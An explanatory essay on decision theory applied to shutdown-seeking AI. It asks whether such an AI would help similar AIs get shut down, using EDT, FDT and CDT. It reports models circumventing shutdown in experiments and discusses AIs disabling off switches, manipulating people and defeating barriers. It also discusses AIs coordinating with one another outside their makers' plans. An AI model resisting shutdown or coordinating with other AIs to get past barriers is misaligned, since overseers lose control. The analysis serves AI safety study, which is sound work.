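# Should a self-interested AI help other AIs like it? Evidential, functional and causal decision theory applied to an AI that wants to be shut down

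## The goal of being shut down and the question of helping other AIs

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. For more than fifty years, philosophers have argued about cases in which a person's choice is evidence about something that the choice does not cause. For most of that time, the standard examples were thought experiments about boxes of money. In March 2026, the same disagreement came up in AI safety, the field that works on keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, in connection with a proposal to give an AI the goal of being shut down. An AI that had this goal and cared about no one else might still have a reason to help other AIs get shut down. Whether it has such a reason depends on how a rational agent should choose, and what it would actually do depends on which decision theory it follows.

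### Why anyone would give an AI this goal

The proposal responds to what researchers call the shutdown problem. An AI with almost any task has a reason to stay switched on, because otherwise the task will not get done. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine told to fetch coffee. If it is intelligent enough, it will see that it can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable the switch. That would undermine any safety plan that relies on people turning a system off once they notice it has become dangerous.

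Researchers disagree about how hard the shutdown problem is. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reviews the main arguments and finds that each needs substantial extra assumptions to support fears of a catastrophe. In the most comprehensive experiment Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, all from 2025) got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. But when researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. So giving an AI the goal of being shut down may address a smaller problem than its proponents fear. The puzzle about helping other AIs arises for any AI with this goal, however serious the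 shutdown problem is.

The idea goes back at least to Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that picks its actions to maximize the total reward it expects. In their model, death amounts to a reward of zero forever. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, zero is the worst an agent can get, and a version of AIXI that already knows how its environment works will avoid certain death. If ordinary rewards lie between −1 and 0, zero is the best outcome, and the same agent will take any action that is sure to kill it. They tentatively suggested that designers could use this as a tripwire, since such an agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of going on to improve itself. They also warned that an agent that wants to destroy itself is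 a hazard unless it has a safe way to do so.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, the philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024) turned this into a fuller proposal. Their AI has a single final goal, its own shutdown. To get useful work out of it, its designers put barriers between the AI and the off switch and lift them once the AI has completed tasks for people. The barriers should be ones that only a dangerous capability could defeat. If the designers are worried about hacking, for instance, they secure the switch so that only a capable hacker could reach it. The AI then has to complete its tasks to be shut down, unless it learns to hack, in which case it will break through the barrier and shut itself down.

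Goldstein and Robinson also argue that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, so it should be easier to train an AI to pursue it. Another advantage they see is that an AI can finish pursuing this goal. An AI whose goal is to make a thousand paperclips can always do a bit more to be sure that it succeeded, such as recounting them or making spares, so in principle it never has to stop, whereas an AI that has shut down does nothing further. The best-known objection, from Nate Soares and colleagues in 2015, is that an AI that wants to be shut down would manipulate people into turning it off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this shows how carefully the barriers must be designed, and that if the barriers fail, the AI ends up off and its designers can try again.

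Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, takes up the idea and adds a variant in which the AI's primary goal is to be shut down and its secondary goal is some useful task, which it pursues if it cannot get itself shut down. The other version is close to Goldstein and Robinson's scheme: shutdown is the only goal, and the AI's makers promise to shut it down in exchange for reasonable work. In both versions, an AI of modest ability cannot shut itself down, so its best option is to do the work. An AI much more capable than its makers realized can shut itself down and does, so they lose its services but are not left with a powerful system they cannot control.

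This is why Conitzer calls the goal "merely" a failsafe. It is like the safety valve on a boiler, which opens only when the pressure gets too high. Designers would still use every other method they have to make the AI pursue its secondary goal safely, and would add the shutdown goal to those methods.

Conitzer acknowledges that the scheme could fail. The paper's rough proof that it would prevent dangerous AI relies on four strong assumptions: the barriers must give way to every dangerous capability before it becomes dangerous, the capabilities of new systems must not jump past that point in one step, the AI must press the switch as soon as it can, and people must then stop building stronger systems. An AI that paused to help others would violate the third assumption. The failsafe is also supposed to leave the world much as it was, but an AI that tries to get other systems turned off is acting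 on the world just when its makers most want it to do nothing.

### Conitzer's passage on other AIs

Conitzer raises the possibility in a few sentences, as one of several ways a very capable AI might pursue its goal that its makers did not foresee. He imagines an AI that thinks about its place in the world and realizes that other AIs probably have the same goal and face similar barriers. It might then wonder whether, just before shutting itself down, it should quickly do something to help them.

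The AI would like other AIs to help it, since their help would make its own shutdown more likely. Because those AIs are similar to it and are thinking about the same question, its decision to help is good evidence that they decide to help too. Its own shutdown is therefore more likely given that it helps than given that it does not. Conitzer suggests that evidential and functional decision theory "may well" favor helping for this reason. Causal decision theory does not, because the AI's help to others does not cause its own shutdown.

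Conitzer doesn't try to settle which theory is right or quantify the argument, and thinks that rewording the goal would probably remove the incentive. Conitzer also grants that this may seem fanciful and that people would probably not expect it from today's AI. But the failsafe is meant for an AI that can think broadly at a human level or beyond, and people are likely to misjudge how sophisticated its thinking is.

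The AI in the argument about helping values only what happens to itself, so it would not help other AIs out of solidarity. If every other AI in the world were shut down and this one stayed on, it would have failed completely. Conitzer mentions, as a separate worry, that a capable AI might begin to care about making the world better for AIs in general. Such an AI would have an ordinary motive to help, and no puzzle would arise. An anonymous reviewer raised another possibility with Goldstein and Robinson, that an AI might come to believe it is identical with all its copies, or with similar versions of itself, and might then try to destroy the whole world to shut down all of "itself." That AI would also have an ordinary motive, because the shutdown of the others would be part of its goal.

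The usual reasons for selfish agents to cooperate are also missing. The argument doesn't require the AIs to talk to one another, bargain, build a reputation or even meet. If the AI has a reason to help, that reason must come only from the fact that other AIs are deciding in much the same way.

### Expected utility, dominance and Newcomb's problem

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the standard rule of rational choice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome if the agent performs the act. For example, if passing an exam has a utility of 10 for a student, the effort of studying has a utility of −1, and studying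 raises the chance of passing from 0.4 to 0.8, then studying has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 and not studying has 0.4 × 10 = 4. If an AI cares only about its own shutdown, we can assign shutdown a utility of 1 and anything else a utility of 0. The expected utility of an act is then the probability that the AI gets shut down if it performs the act.

A second principle is dominance. One act dominates another if it leads to a better outcome whatever the state of the world, so choosing between them seems to require no probabilities. But an argument from dominance is good only where the state of the world does not depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass, and also if he is going to fail, so he may as well not study. He is mistaken because whether he passes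 depends on whether he studies. Much of the dispute between the decision theories is about what "depend" should mean here.

The issue became pressing with Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already guessed the agent's choice and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it guessed "opaque box alone," or nothing if it guessed "both." If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents who take one box leave with $990,000 on average and agents who take both leave with $11,000, so expected utility calculated from the probabilities given each choice favors taking one box. But the money is already in the box or it is not, and in either case taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so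 dominance favors taking both. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) says that 57 years of debate "have not led to a consensus."

In the prisoner's dilemma, two people who cannot communicate must each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the other player is a copy of oneself, or at least someone who reasons in exactly the same way. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses payoffs of $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defection still dominates, but the twins will almost certainly make the same choice, so a player who cooperates can expect a million dollars and a player who defects can expect a thousand.

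These figures match those of Newcomb's problem, and Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the two puzzles are the same. Each prisoner can take a thousand dollars for certain and may also receive a million, depending on the choice of another prisoner who thinks alike. In Newcomb's problem, the million depends on a prediction of the agent's choice. In both cases, the agent cannot influence what the million depends on. Lewis pointed out that one way to predict what someone will do is to watch a replica of that person in the same predicament, so the other prisoner can stand in for the predictor, even if the replica is not a very good one.

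This reasoning could pass for a philosophical curiosity partly because people seldom meet their psychological twins. But *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), a paper on cooperation among language models that Conitzer co-wrote, notes that AI agents that interact with one another often already run on the same family of models, and sometimes on exactly the same system. Two such agents may use the same module to make their decisions. Even models from different companies have turned out to make similar errors and some similar strategic choices. We can therefore no longer safely assume that separate agents decide independently.

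### Two AIs and a prisoner's dilemma

A numerical example makes Conitzer's question easier to handle. Suppose two AIs, A and B, each have the shutdown goal. If neither helps the other, each has a 0.5 chance of being shut down. Helping takes effort the helper could have spent on its own shutdown, so it lowers the helper's chance by 0.1 and raises the other AI's chance by 0.3. A's chance of shutdown is therefore 0.5, minus 0.1 if A helps, plus 0.3 if B helps, and the same goes for B with the roles reversed.

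| | B helps | B does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | A: 0.7, B: 0.7 | A: 0.4, B: 0.8 |
| **A does not help** | A: 0.8, B: 0.4 | A: 0.5, B: 0.5 |

The figures are made up to keep the arithmetic easy, and their exact values matter less than the following assumptions. The AIs decide once, separately, and neither learns the other's choice until it is too late to respond. Both know everything in the table. The secondary goal plays no role, so each AI's utility is its own chance of shutdown. Neither AI has yet secured its own shutdown, whereas in Conitzer's passage the AI helps others just before it turns itself off. An AI at that point might have nothing left to gain from anyone's help, which is a separate problem.

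This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B helps, A has a 0.8 chance of shutdown if it does not help and 0.7 if it does. If B does not help, A's chances are 0.5 and 0.4. Whatever B does, A loses 0.1 by helping, so not helping dominates. The same is true for B. Yet if both AIs act on this reasoning, each has a 0.5 chance, when each could have had 0.7 if both had helped. In the terms of Lewis's story, the 0.1 that an AI keeps by not helping is the thousand dollars, and the 0.3 that it gains if the other AI helps is the million.

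Finally, suppose that A and B are similar agents, meaning that they decide in similar enough ways that one's choice is evidence about the other's. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, and A does not help. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected value given that it performs that act, and A helps if its helping is strong enough evidence that B helps too. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed as an improvement on the other two, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, and A helps if B runs the same procedure.

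## The evidential case: helping is a sign that others will help

Richard Jeffrey set out evidential decision theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Ahmed, in *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), summarizes it in one instruction: "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." By this rule, A should help B if A would rather learn that it will help than that it won't.

Ahmed calls the measure of how welcome such a report would be the act's news value. It is the act's expected utility, worked out with the probability of each state of the world given the act. *The Logic of Decision* is the starting point for *An Introduction to Evidential Decision Theory*, which gives a formula equivalent to this one:

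V(act) = Σ P(state | act) × u(act, state)

The vertical bar means "given." In everyday decisions, EDT gives the same answers as a calculation based on causes, because an act usually makes a state more likely mainly by helping to cause it. But the probability of a state given an act can also be high because the two share a cause. EDT counts both kinds of connection equally.

Ahmed defends this by pointing out that decisions are events in the world like any others. In his view, outside influences shape how we decide as much as how we digest our food, and EDT is the only theory that fully accepts this. This is perhaps easier to accept about an AI than about a person, because an AI's choice comes from its software and training. If B has similar software and training, A's own choice gives it evidence about B.

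### How strong the link must be

In the two-AI example, the only thing A is unsure of is whether B will help. Let h1 be the probability that B helps if A helps, and h0 the probability that B helps if A does not. If A helps, its chance of shutdown is 0.7 when B helps too and 0.4 when B does not, so the news value of helping is

0.7 × h1 + 0.4 × (1 − h1) = 0.4 + 0.3 × h1.

In the same way, the news value of not helping is 0.5 + 0.3 × h0. Helping is therefore better by 0.3 × (h1 − h0) − 0.1. The difference h1 − h0, written Δ, is the strength of the link between the two AIs. A should help if Δ is more than 1/3.

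The same steps work for other figures. If helping costs the helper c and gives the other AI b, an agent that follows EDT helps when b × Δ is greater than c. (This assumes that the cost and the benefit are the same whatever the other AI does. Where they vary, the agent has to go back to the full formula.)

| Strength of the link | h1 and h0 | A's chance if it helps | A's chance if it does not | Gain from helping |
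|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ = 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Δ = 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.575 | +0.05 |
| Δ = 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.62 | −0.04 |

With an exact copy, A gains a lot by helping. At Δ = 0.5 it gains a little, and at Δ = 0.2 it should keep its 0.1.

Whether A should help depends on how much more likely B is to help if A does, not on how likely B is to help overall. Suppose that A puts the probability of B's help at 0.95 if A helps and 0.75 if A does not. The difference is only 0.2, so A should not help, even though it expects B to. Now suppose that B has a 0.4 chance of helping if A helps and no chance if A does not. B probably won't help in either case, but A should still help, because its chance of being shut down is 0.52 if it helps and 0.5 if it does not.

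Lewis gave an equivalent threshold in his 1979 paper on the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem. He measured how reliably one prisoner's choice predicts the other's by averaging the probability that they choose alike if the first cooperates and the probability that they choose alike if the first defects. In our notation, this average is (h1 + 1 − h0)/2, or (1 + Δ)/2. Lewis showed that non-causal expected value favors cooperation when the average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the cost to the benefit. If the cost is a thousand dollars and the benefit is a million, the threshold is 0.5005, just above chance. In the two-AI example, r is 1/3, so A has to expect B to match its choice more than two-thirds of the time.

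Lewis wanted to show how little similarity it takes for the two conceptions of rationality to conflict. He sided with the causalists and thought that a prisoner should defect however alike the two prisoners were. José Luis Bermúdez later challenged his claim that the two puzzles are the same, and *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes 2013) defended it. A's calculation doesn't depend on who is right, because the EDT formula applies directly to the prisoner's dilemma.

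### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter brought the idea that similar thinkers should cooperate to a wide audience in his *Scientific American* column in 1983, though a few philosophers had already argued for it. The column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), describes a game he played with twenty friends. Each friend chose C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting anyone, and played that move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would therefore earn $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

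Hofstadter thought the right answer was C. If reasoning alone settles the question, everyone who reasons well must reach the same answer. The only possible results are then twenty Cs or twenty Ds, and each player prefers twenty Cs. He called players superrational if they take this into account and rely on the others to do the same.

He used an example from arithmetic to answer people who thought this sounded like magic. Two schoolchildren on opposite sides of the country who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. If one of them first writes 49 and then finds her mistake, she will also revise her guess about the other child's answer, without changing what the other child wrote.

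Fourteen friends defected and earned $43 each, while six cooperated and earned $15 each. Some of the six had reasons unrelated to Hofstadter's. One flipped a coin, and another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Scott Buresh, who defected, assumed that the others were thinking much as he was. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he predicted that about a third of them would cooperate, and he defected because that paid better against such a group. He used his own inclinations as evidence about the other players, but not his final decision.

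Twenty replies count against Hofstadter's assumption that bright people who think hard about the problem will all reach the same answer, though they can't show what it is rational to do. EDT needs only the weaker assumption that Δ is large enough. Lewis noted that two prisoners may be alike because they are prone to the same kinds of irrationality, not only because they both reason well. Two AIs that had picked up the same quirk in training could be linked in that way.

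In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Oesterheld rests the argument mainly on similarity between the players. He begins with exact copies and gradually makes them less alike. For example, one might have forgotten a childhood memory or received the instructions in a different font. These differences hardly weaken the link between the players' choices. Larger ones weaken it more, but one player's choice can still be evidence of what the other will do. He doubts that people are often similar enough for the argument to have much force.

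The link also depends on what the players know. Oesterheld imagines a player who is about to mail in a C when a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting these games tells her that eighteen of the other nineteen players will defect. She now learns almost nothing new about them from her own choice, so she has no evidential reason left to cooperate. As Oesterheld puts it, "Lack of knowledge is evidential power." In the two-AI example, good independent evidence that B will help, or that it won't, brings h1 and h0 close together.

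Since people on Earth usually have such evidence about one another, Oesterheld applied the argument to agents in distant parts of the universe, about whom we know very little. Researchers now call this idea evidential cooperation in large worlds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of work on the idea includes several pieces about AI, though the center no longer treats the topic as a research priority. How closely the decisions of real AI systems are linked is a separate, largely empirical question.

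### Helping an AI that cannot help back

Oesterheld shows that the argument also works when the agents cannot return favors, as A and B can in the two-AI example. In his "donation circle," each of six players can either give $5 to the next player or take $2 for themselves, so no player can benefit the one who might benefit them. But if the players think alike, someone who gives has reason to expect that the player before them gives too, and so to receive $5 in place of the $2 they gave up. By the rule above, giving is worthwhile if the link with the previous player is stronger than 2/5.

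Suppose six AIs are in a circle, with the same costs and benefits as in the running example. A can help B, B can help C, and so on around to F, which can help A. The threshold is still 1/3, but it now applies to A's link with F. A would have the same reason to help B even if B could never do anything for A.

Ordinary reciprocity is fragile in such a circle. If the game were repeated, the players could in principle keep helping by each copying what the previous player had done, but a single player who failed to pass the favor on would stop it, and this is more likely in a longer circle. The length makes no difference to the evidential argument, which depends only on how closely each player resembles the one before.

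Oesterheld also considers a line of players, in which the first can give but has nobody to receive from. This is closer to Conitzer's case, because an AI that helps others just before shutting itself down can benefit only those still running, and can have received help only from AIs that acted earlier. If the line is long and players do not know their positions, each probably has a predecessor and so has a reason to give. If they know their positions, the first player has no reason to give, the second can work this out and has none either, and the same reasoning may continue down the line until nobody gives.

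### Many AIs

When A's help reaches several AIs, A has to consider what its choice indicates about each of them. For each one, A multiplies how much that AI's help would raise A's chance of being shut down by the strength of the link between their two choices. A then adds up the results and helps if the total exceeds what it gives up by helping.

Suppose helping still lowers A's own chance by 0.1 but now raises every other AI's chance by only 0.04. With one other AI, helping is never worthwhile, because even an exact copy would add only 0.04 to A's chance. With ten others, A's chance rises by 0.4 if they all help, so A should help if its link with each of them is stronger than 0.25. The links need not be equal. Three exact copies among the ten would be enough, since 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, even if A's choice were no evidence about what the other seven would do. An AI that tended to do the opposite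 of what A does would weaken the case for helping.

Oesterheld's main example works in the same way. Each of twenty players can either give $2 to every other player or take $5. With only two players, neither would have a reason to give, even if they were copies of each other. With twenty, a player who gives could receive up to $38 from the others, so a link of about 0.13 with each of them is enough to make giving the better choice.

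A larger number of AIs lowers the threshold only when one act helps many of them. If A lost 0.1 for each AI it helped, and each of those AIs gained 0.3, the threshold would stay at 1/3 however many there were. An AI that follows EDT would therefore have more reason to do something that helps many others at once, such as publishing a way past a barrier they all face, than to help only one.

### The argument from results

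Suppose a thousand AIs follow EDT and another thousand follow CDT. Each AI faces the two-AI problem with a partner from its own group that it knows is an exact copy of itself. The AIs in the EDT group all help, and about 700 of them are shut down. None of the AIs in the CDT group help, and about 500 of them are shut down. All two thousand had the same goal and options, so the EDT group seems to have chosen better.

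Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, say the best-known argument for EDT is that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem can know in advance that they will probably leave richer than those who take both. The argument is named after a taunt that Lewis attributes to one-boxers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981): if you're so smart, why aren't you rich? Lewis thought causalists had a good answer, but he conceded that evidentialists could consistently reject it, and he called the dispute a standoff.

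The philosopher Frank Arntzenius tried to use the argument against EDT, with a bet on baseball. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. A perfect predictor tells you before you bet whether your bet will win. If it will, you would rather win $2 than $1. If it won't, you would rather lose $1 than $2. Either way, EDT favors the Red Sox. But people who always bet on the Red Sox lose an average of 70 cents a game, while people who always bet on the Yankees gain 70 cents.

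Ahmed and Price reply that the example is subtly incoherent and averages over the wrong set of bets. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a 2021 blog post that shares Lewis's title, Ahmed would compare only people who have the same information when they choose. Among those who have heard that their bet will win, the ones who bet on the Red Sox do better. Schwarz objects that anyone who insists on this comparison is already assuming EDT. He prefers to compare people for whom everything outside their control is the same, but admits he has no neutral argument for that either.

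The baseball case does not change the count of 700 against 500, because the two AIs hear no such forecast, but it does make the count a less persuasive argument for EDT. A causalist can accept both figures and still deny that they come from comparing the right AIs. Schwarz is probably right that neither side can settle this without relying on its own theory.

### Good news and good effects

Weirich (2015), reviewing Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes the whole debate as one about whether a rational choice aims at good effects or at good news. The standard complaint against EDT is that it aims at good news. Lewis made this complaint in 1981, writing that the theory recommends an irrational policy of managing the news and "commends the ostrich as rational." In the two-AI example, A's help does not change what B does. It lowers A's own chance of shutdown by 0.1 and gives A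 only a more encouraging view of its prospects.

Jeffrey's answer was that an agent makes the news rather than waiting to hear it. Ahmed adds that the real ostrich is someone who tampers with their own beliefs, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because an agent calculates news value with its current probabilities, and by those probabilities people who take the pill are no better off than anyone else. Likewise, A would gain nothing by reprogramming itself to believe that B will help, because B is no more likely to help an AI that has done so. But B is more likely to help if A helps. It seems reasonable for A to estimate its chance of shutdown if it helps by looking at the possibilities in which it does help, and in most of those B helps too.

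Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think that Lewis was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem does not prove it, and they offer a different case. John's captors have flipped a fair coin. They will release him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. A light in his cell flashes twice, either red or green. Each flash has a 90% chance of being red if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads. When John sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later flash red too. His captors then erase his memory, so he never knows which flash he is seeing. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

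John now sees a red flash. If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he faces torture. If he does pay, both flashes may be red, in which case the second adds no information and the chance of torture is still 90%. Or the first may have been green, in which case the two flashes cancel out and the chance is 50%. Since he can't tell which, his confidence that he faces torture should be between 50% and 90%. Paying is therefore good news, so under EDT he should pay, even though paying only makes the light less reliable. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the calculation depends on disputed views about how people should reason when they don't know what time it is. On one view, John would have no reason to pay.

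If the case works, it is a serious objection to EDT as a general theory, but a weaker one to the argument for helping. John's payment has no connection with how the coin landed and changes only how much he can learn from the light. A's and B's choices, however, come from similar ways of deciding, and B's choice affects whether A gets shut down. Isaacs and Levinstein themselves point out that an agent can take one box in Newcomb's problem without choosing acts for the good news they bring, because functional decision theory recommends taking one box and also recommends that John keep his dollar.

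## The functional case: one decision procedure at work in many AIs

Functional decision theory (FDT) can give the evidentialist answer to Newcomb's problem and the causalist answer about John's dollar because it counts only some of the connections between a choice and the rest of the world. Yudkowsky and Soares developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Levinstein and Soares defended it in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020). Under FDT, A should help B if B is an exact copy of A. But Conitzer's argument is about AIs that are merely similar, and the theory is unfinished for those.

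### Choosing an output

Under FDT, an agent thinks of its choice as the output of a mathematical function, a fixed rule that takes in beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. Other physical systems may compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048, an example much like Hofstadter's two schoolchildren. They say that the behavior of two systems "subjunctively depends" on a function when both compute it.

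They treat causal dependence as a special case of this. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows, she would have written something else had the calculator shown a different answer. There is no dependence when two things match by coincidence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

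The formula that Levinstein and Soares give for expected utility differs from the evidential one in a single place:

U(act) = Σ P(state | do(my procedure outputs act)) × u(act, state)

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. The agent has a graph in which arrows show what depends on what. To work out what follows from do(X = x), it sets X to x, recalculates everything that can be reached by following arrows from X, and leaves the rest unchanged. In Pearl-style versions of CDT, X is the agent's physical act. In FDT, which Levinstein and Soares sum up as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action," X is the output of the agent's decision procedure, given its beliefs, goals and observations.

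### Two exact copies

Suppose that B is an exact copy of A and has the same information. A's graph then has one variable for the procedure's output, with an arrow to A's act and another to B's. A first imagines setting this variable to "help." Both AIs then help, and A's chance of shutdown is 0.7. A next imagines setting it to "don't help." Neither AI then helps, and A's chance is 0.5. Since 0.7 is higher, the procedure outputs "help" in both machines.

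The outcomes in which only one AI helps never come up. The argument from dominance depends on them, because it holds B's choice fixed while A's changes. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the true sum remains 7336. They also consider why A doesn't switch and take the 0.8 once it is confident that both AIs will help. They answer, for Newcomb's problem, that an agent who imagines switching has to imagine its procedure giving a different output. In A's case, B would then not help either.

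The copying doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a fault makes B do the opposite of the procedure's output one time in ten. A's chance is then 0.67 if the output is "help" and 0.53 if it is "don't help." If A is instead unsure whether B is a copy or a system whose choice is unrelated to A's, Δ is the probability that B is a copy, and A should help if that probability is above 1/3.

### Shared procedures and shared quirks

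If A and B are exact copies, A should make the same choice under FDT as under EDT. The two theories differ when A's choice is evidence about B's for a reason other than a shared decision procedure.

Suppose an accident in training left some AIs with a quirk that sometimes overrides their reasoning and makes them help. A and B come from the same batch, so either both have the quirk or neither does, and A cannot tell which. If A helps, A is more likely to have the quirk, so B is also more likely to have it and to help. If this makes Δ equal to 0.5, A gains 0.05 by helping under EDT. But A's conclusion about whether to help does not affect whether B has the quirk. If the two AIs' reasoning is otherwise unrelated, A loses 0.1 by helping under FDT.

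The best-known case of this kind is the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and causes a fatal cancer in 99% of those who have it. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. An agent doesn't know whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. On the usual account, EDT recommends that she not smoke, because smoking would be a sign that she has the lesion. CDT and FDT both recommend smoking.

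The lesion case has the same probabilities as Newcomb's problem, so an agent that considers only probabilities must treat the two cases alike. Yudkowsky and Soares think the cases differ, because Newcomb's predictor works out what the agent's decision procedure will output and a lesion does not.

Many evidentialists deny that EDT goes wrong here. According to the "tickle defense," which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed, the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, and the agent can notice whether she wants to. Once she has noticed, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so she may as well smoke. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a 2018 blog post based on his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz complains that they rely on such cases even though Ahmed and Price have argued that these would have to be highly unusual. Yudkowsky and Soares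 partly agree. They call the smoking lesion "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it, because if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion.

The tickle defense would also work for the quirk. If A can notice that something is pushing it to help, it already has most of the evidence about B that helping would give it, so A should keep its 0.1 under either theory. But evidentialists may not like what else the defense implies. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it can yield a version of EDT in which an agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and an AI that reasoned this way might refuse to help even its own copy.

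They put more weight on a case where self-knowledge makes no difference. An agent hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out the truth and sends her a letter, explaining that it did so only because exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or she has termites and will not pay. Given that the letter has come, paying is certain proof that there are no termites, so under EDT she pays. Under FDT she reasons that her procedure affects whether she receives such letters but not whether she has termites, so she refuses.

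This is a better argument against EDT than the smoking lesion, though it doesn't change the case for helping an exact copy. It suggests that A should care why its choice is correlated with B's. FDT supports helping if the correlation comes from a shared decision procedure, but if it comes from a shared quirk, only EDT might support helping.

### AIs that are similar but not copies

Suppose B is a later version of A, retrained on slightly different data. B computes a different function from A's, although the two usually agree. To use FDT, A needs to know what B would do if A's procedure gave a different output. FDT's formula cannot provide the answer, because it requires a graph that already contains it. If A draws no arrow from its own procedure to B's act, it loses 0.1 by helping, but if it draws an arrow as strong as the one for an exact copy, it gains 0.2. An arrow of intermediate strength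 gives a result in between, and FDT does not yet include a method for choosing the arrow.

FDT's proponents acknowledge that the theory is unfinished. Levinstein and Soares write that if a predictor runs a decent but imperfect approximation of an agent, the two outputs "should still counterfactually covary," but that nobody has a full theory of when two procedures are similar in the relevant way. Yudkowsky and Soares call working out such dependencies from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. So people who say that FDT favors helping similar AIs are stating what they expect a finished version of the theory to recommend, not a result anyone has derived.

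A calculation in Yudkowsky and Soares's own paper points the other way. In their analysis of the smoking lesion, people with and without the lesion follow the same decision theory but have different goals, since only some of them like smoking. They represent the two groups' outputs as separate variables, and when they change one, they leave the other as it was. They weren't discussing near-copies, and using separate variables doesn't affect the answer in that problem. But if A treated B this way, A would have no reason to help.

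The exact-copy argument might not apply even to two AIs with identical software, because an agent's goal is one of the inputs to its decision procedure. If A's goal refers to A by name and B's goal refers to B by name, the two AIs run the same program on different inputs. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, both players have the same first-person preferences, since each ranks "I defect and she cooperates" first. The exact-copy argument applies to the two AIs without further assumptions only if their shutdown goals are also in the first person.

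The problem of near-copies rests on a more basic one. A function cannot have a different output from the one it has, any more than 6288 + 1048 can be 7337. An agent that follows FDT therefore has to ask what would be true if something impossible were true. Schwarz objects that we have no good models for this. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. So if the procedure had a different output, Newcomb's opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. Schwarz also asks whether an agent that supposes a different output for one problem may hold fixed the output for a slightly different problem. The answer matters a great deal for A and B, because their situations will rarely match in every detail.

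Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if some conjecture were false, even when it may be provably true. And an agent doesn't need to handle every impossible supposition, only questions such as how a predictor's prediction would have differed. That seems a fair reason to keep working on the problem, but it doesn't help A much in the meantime.

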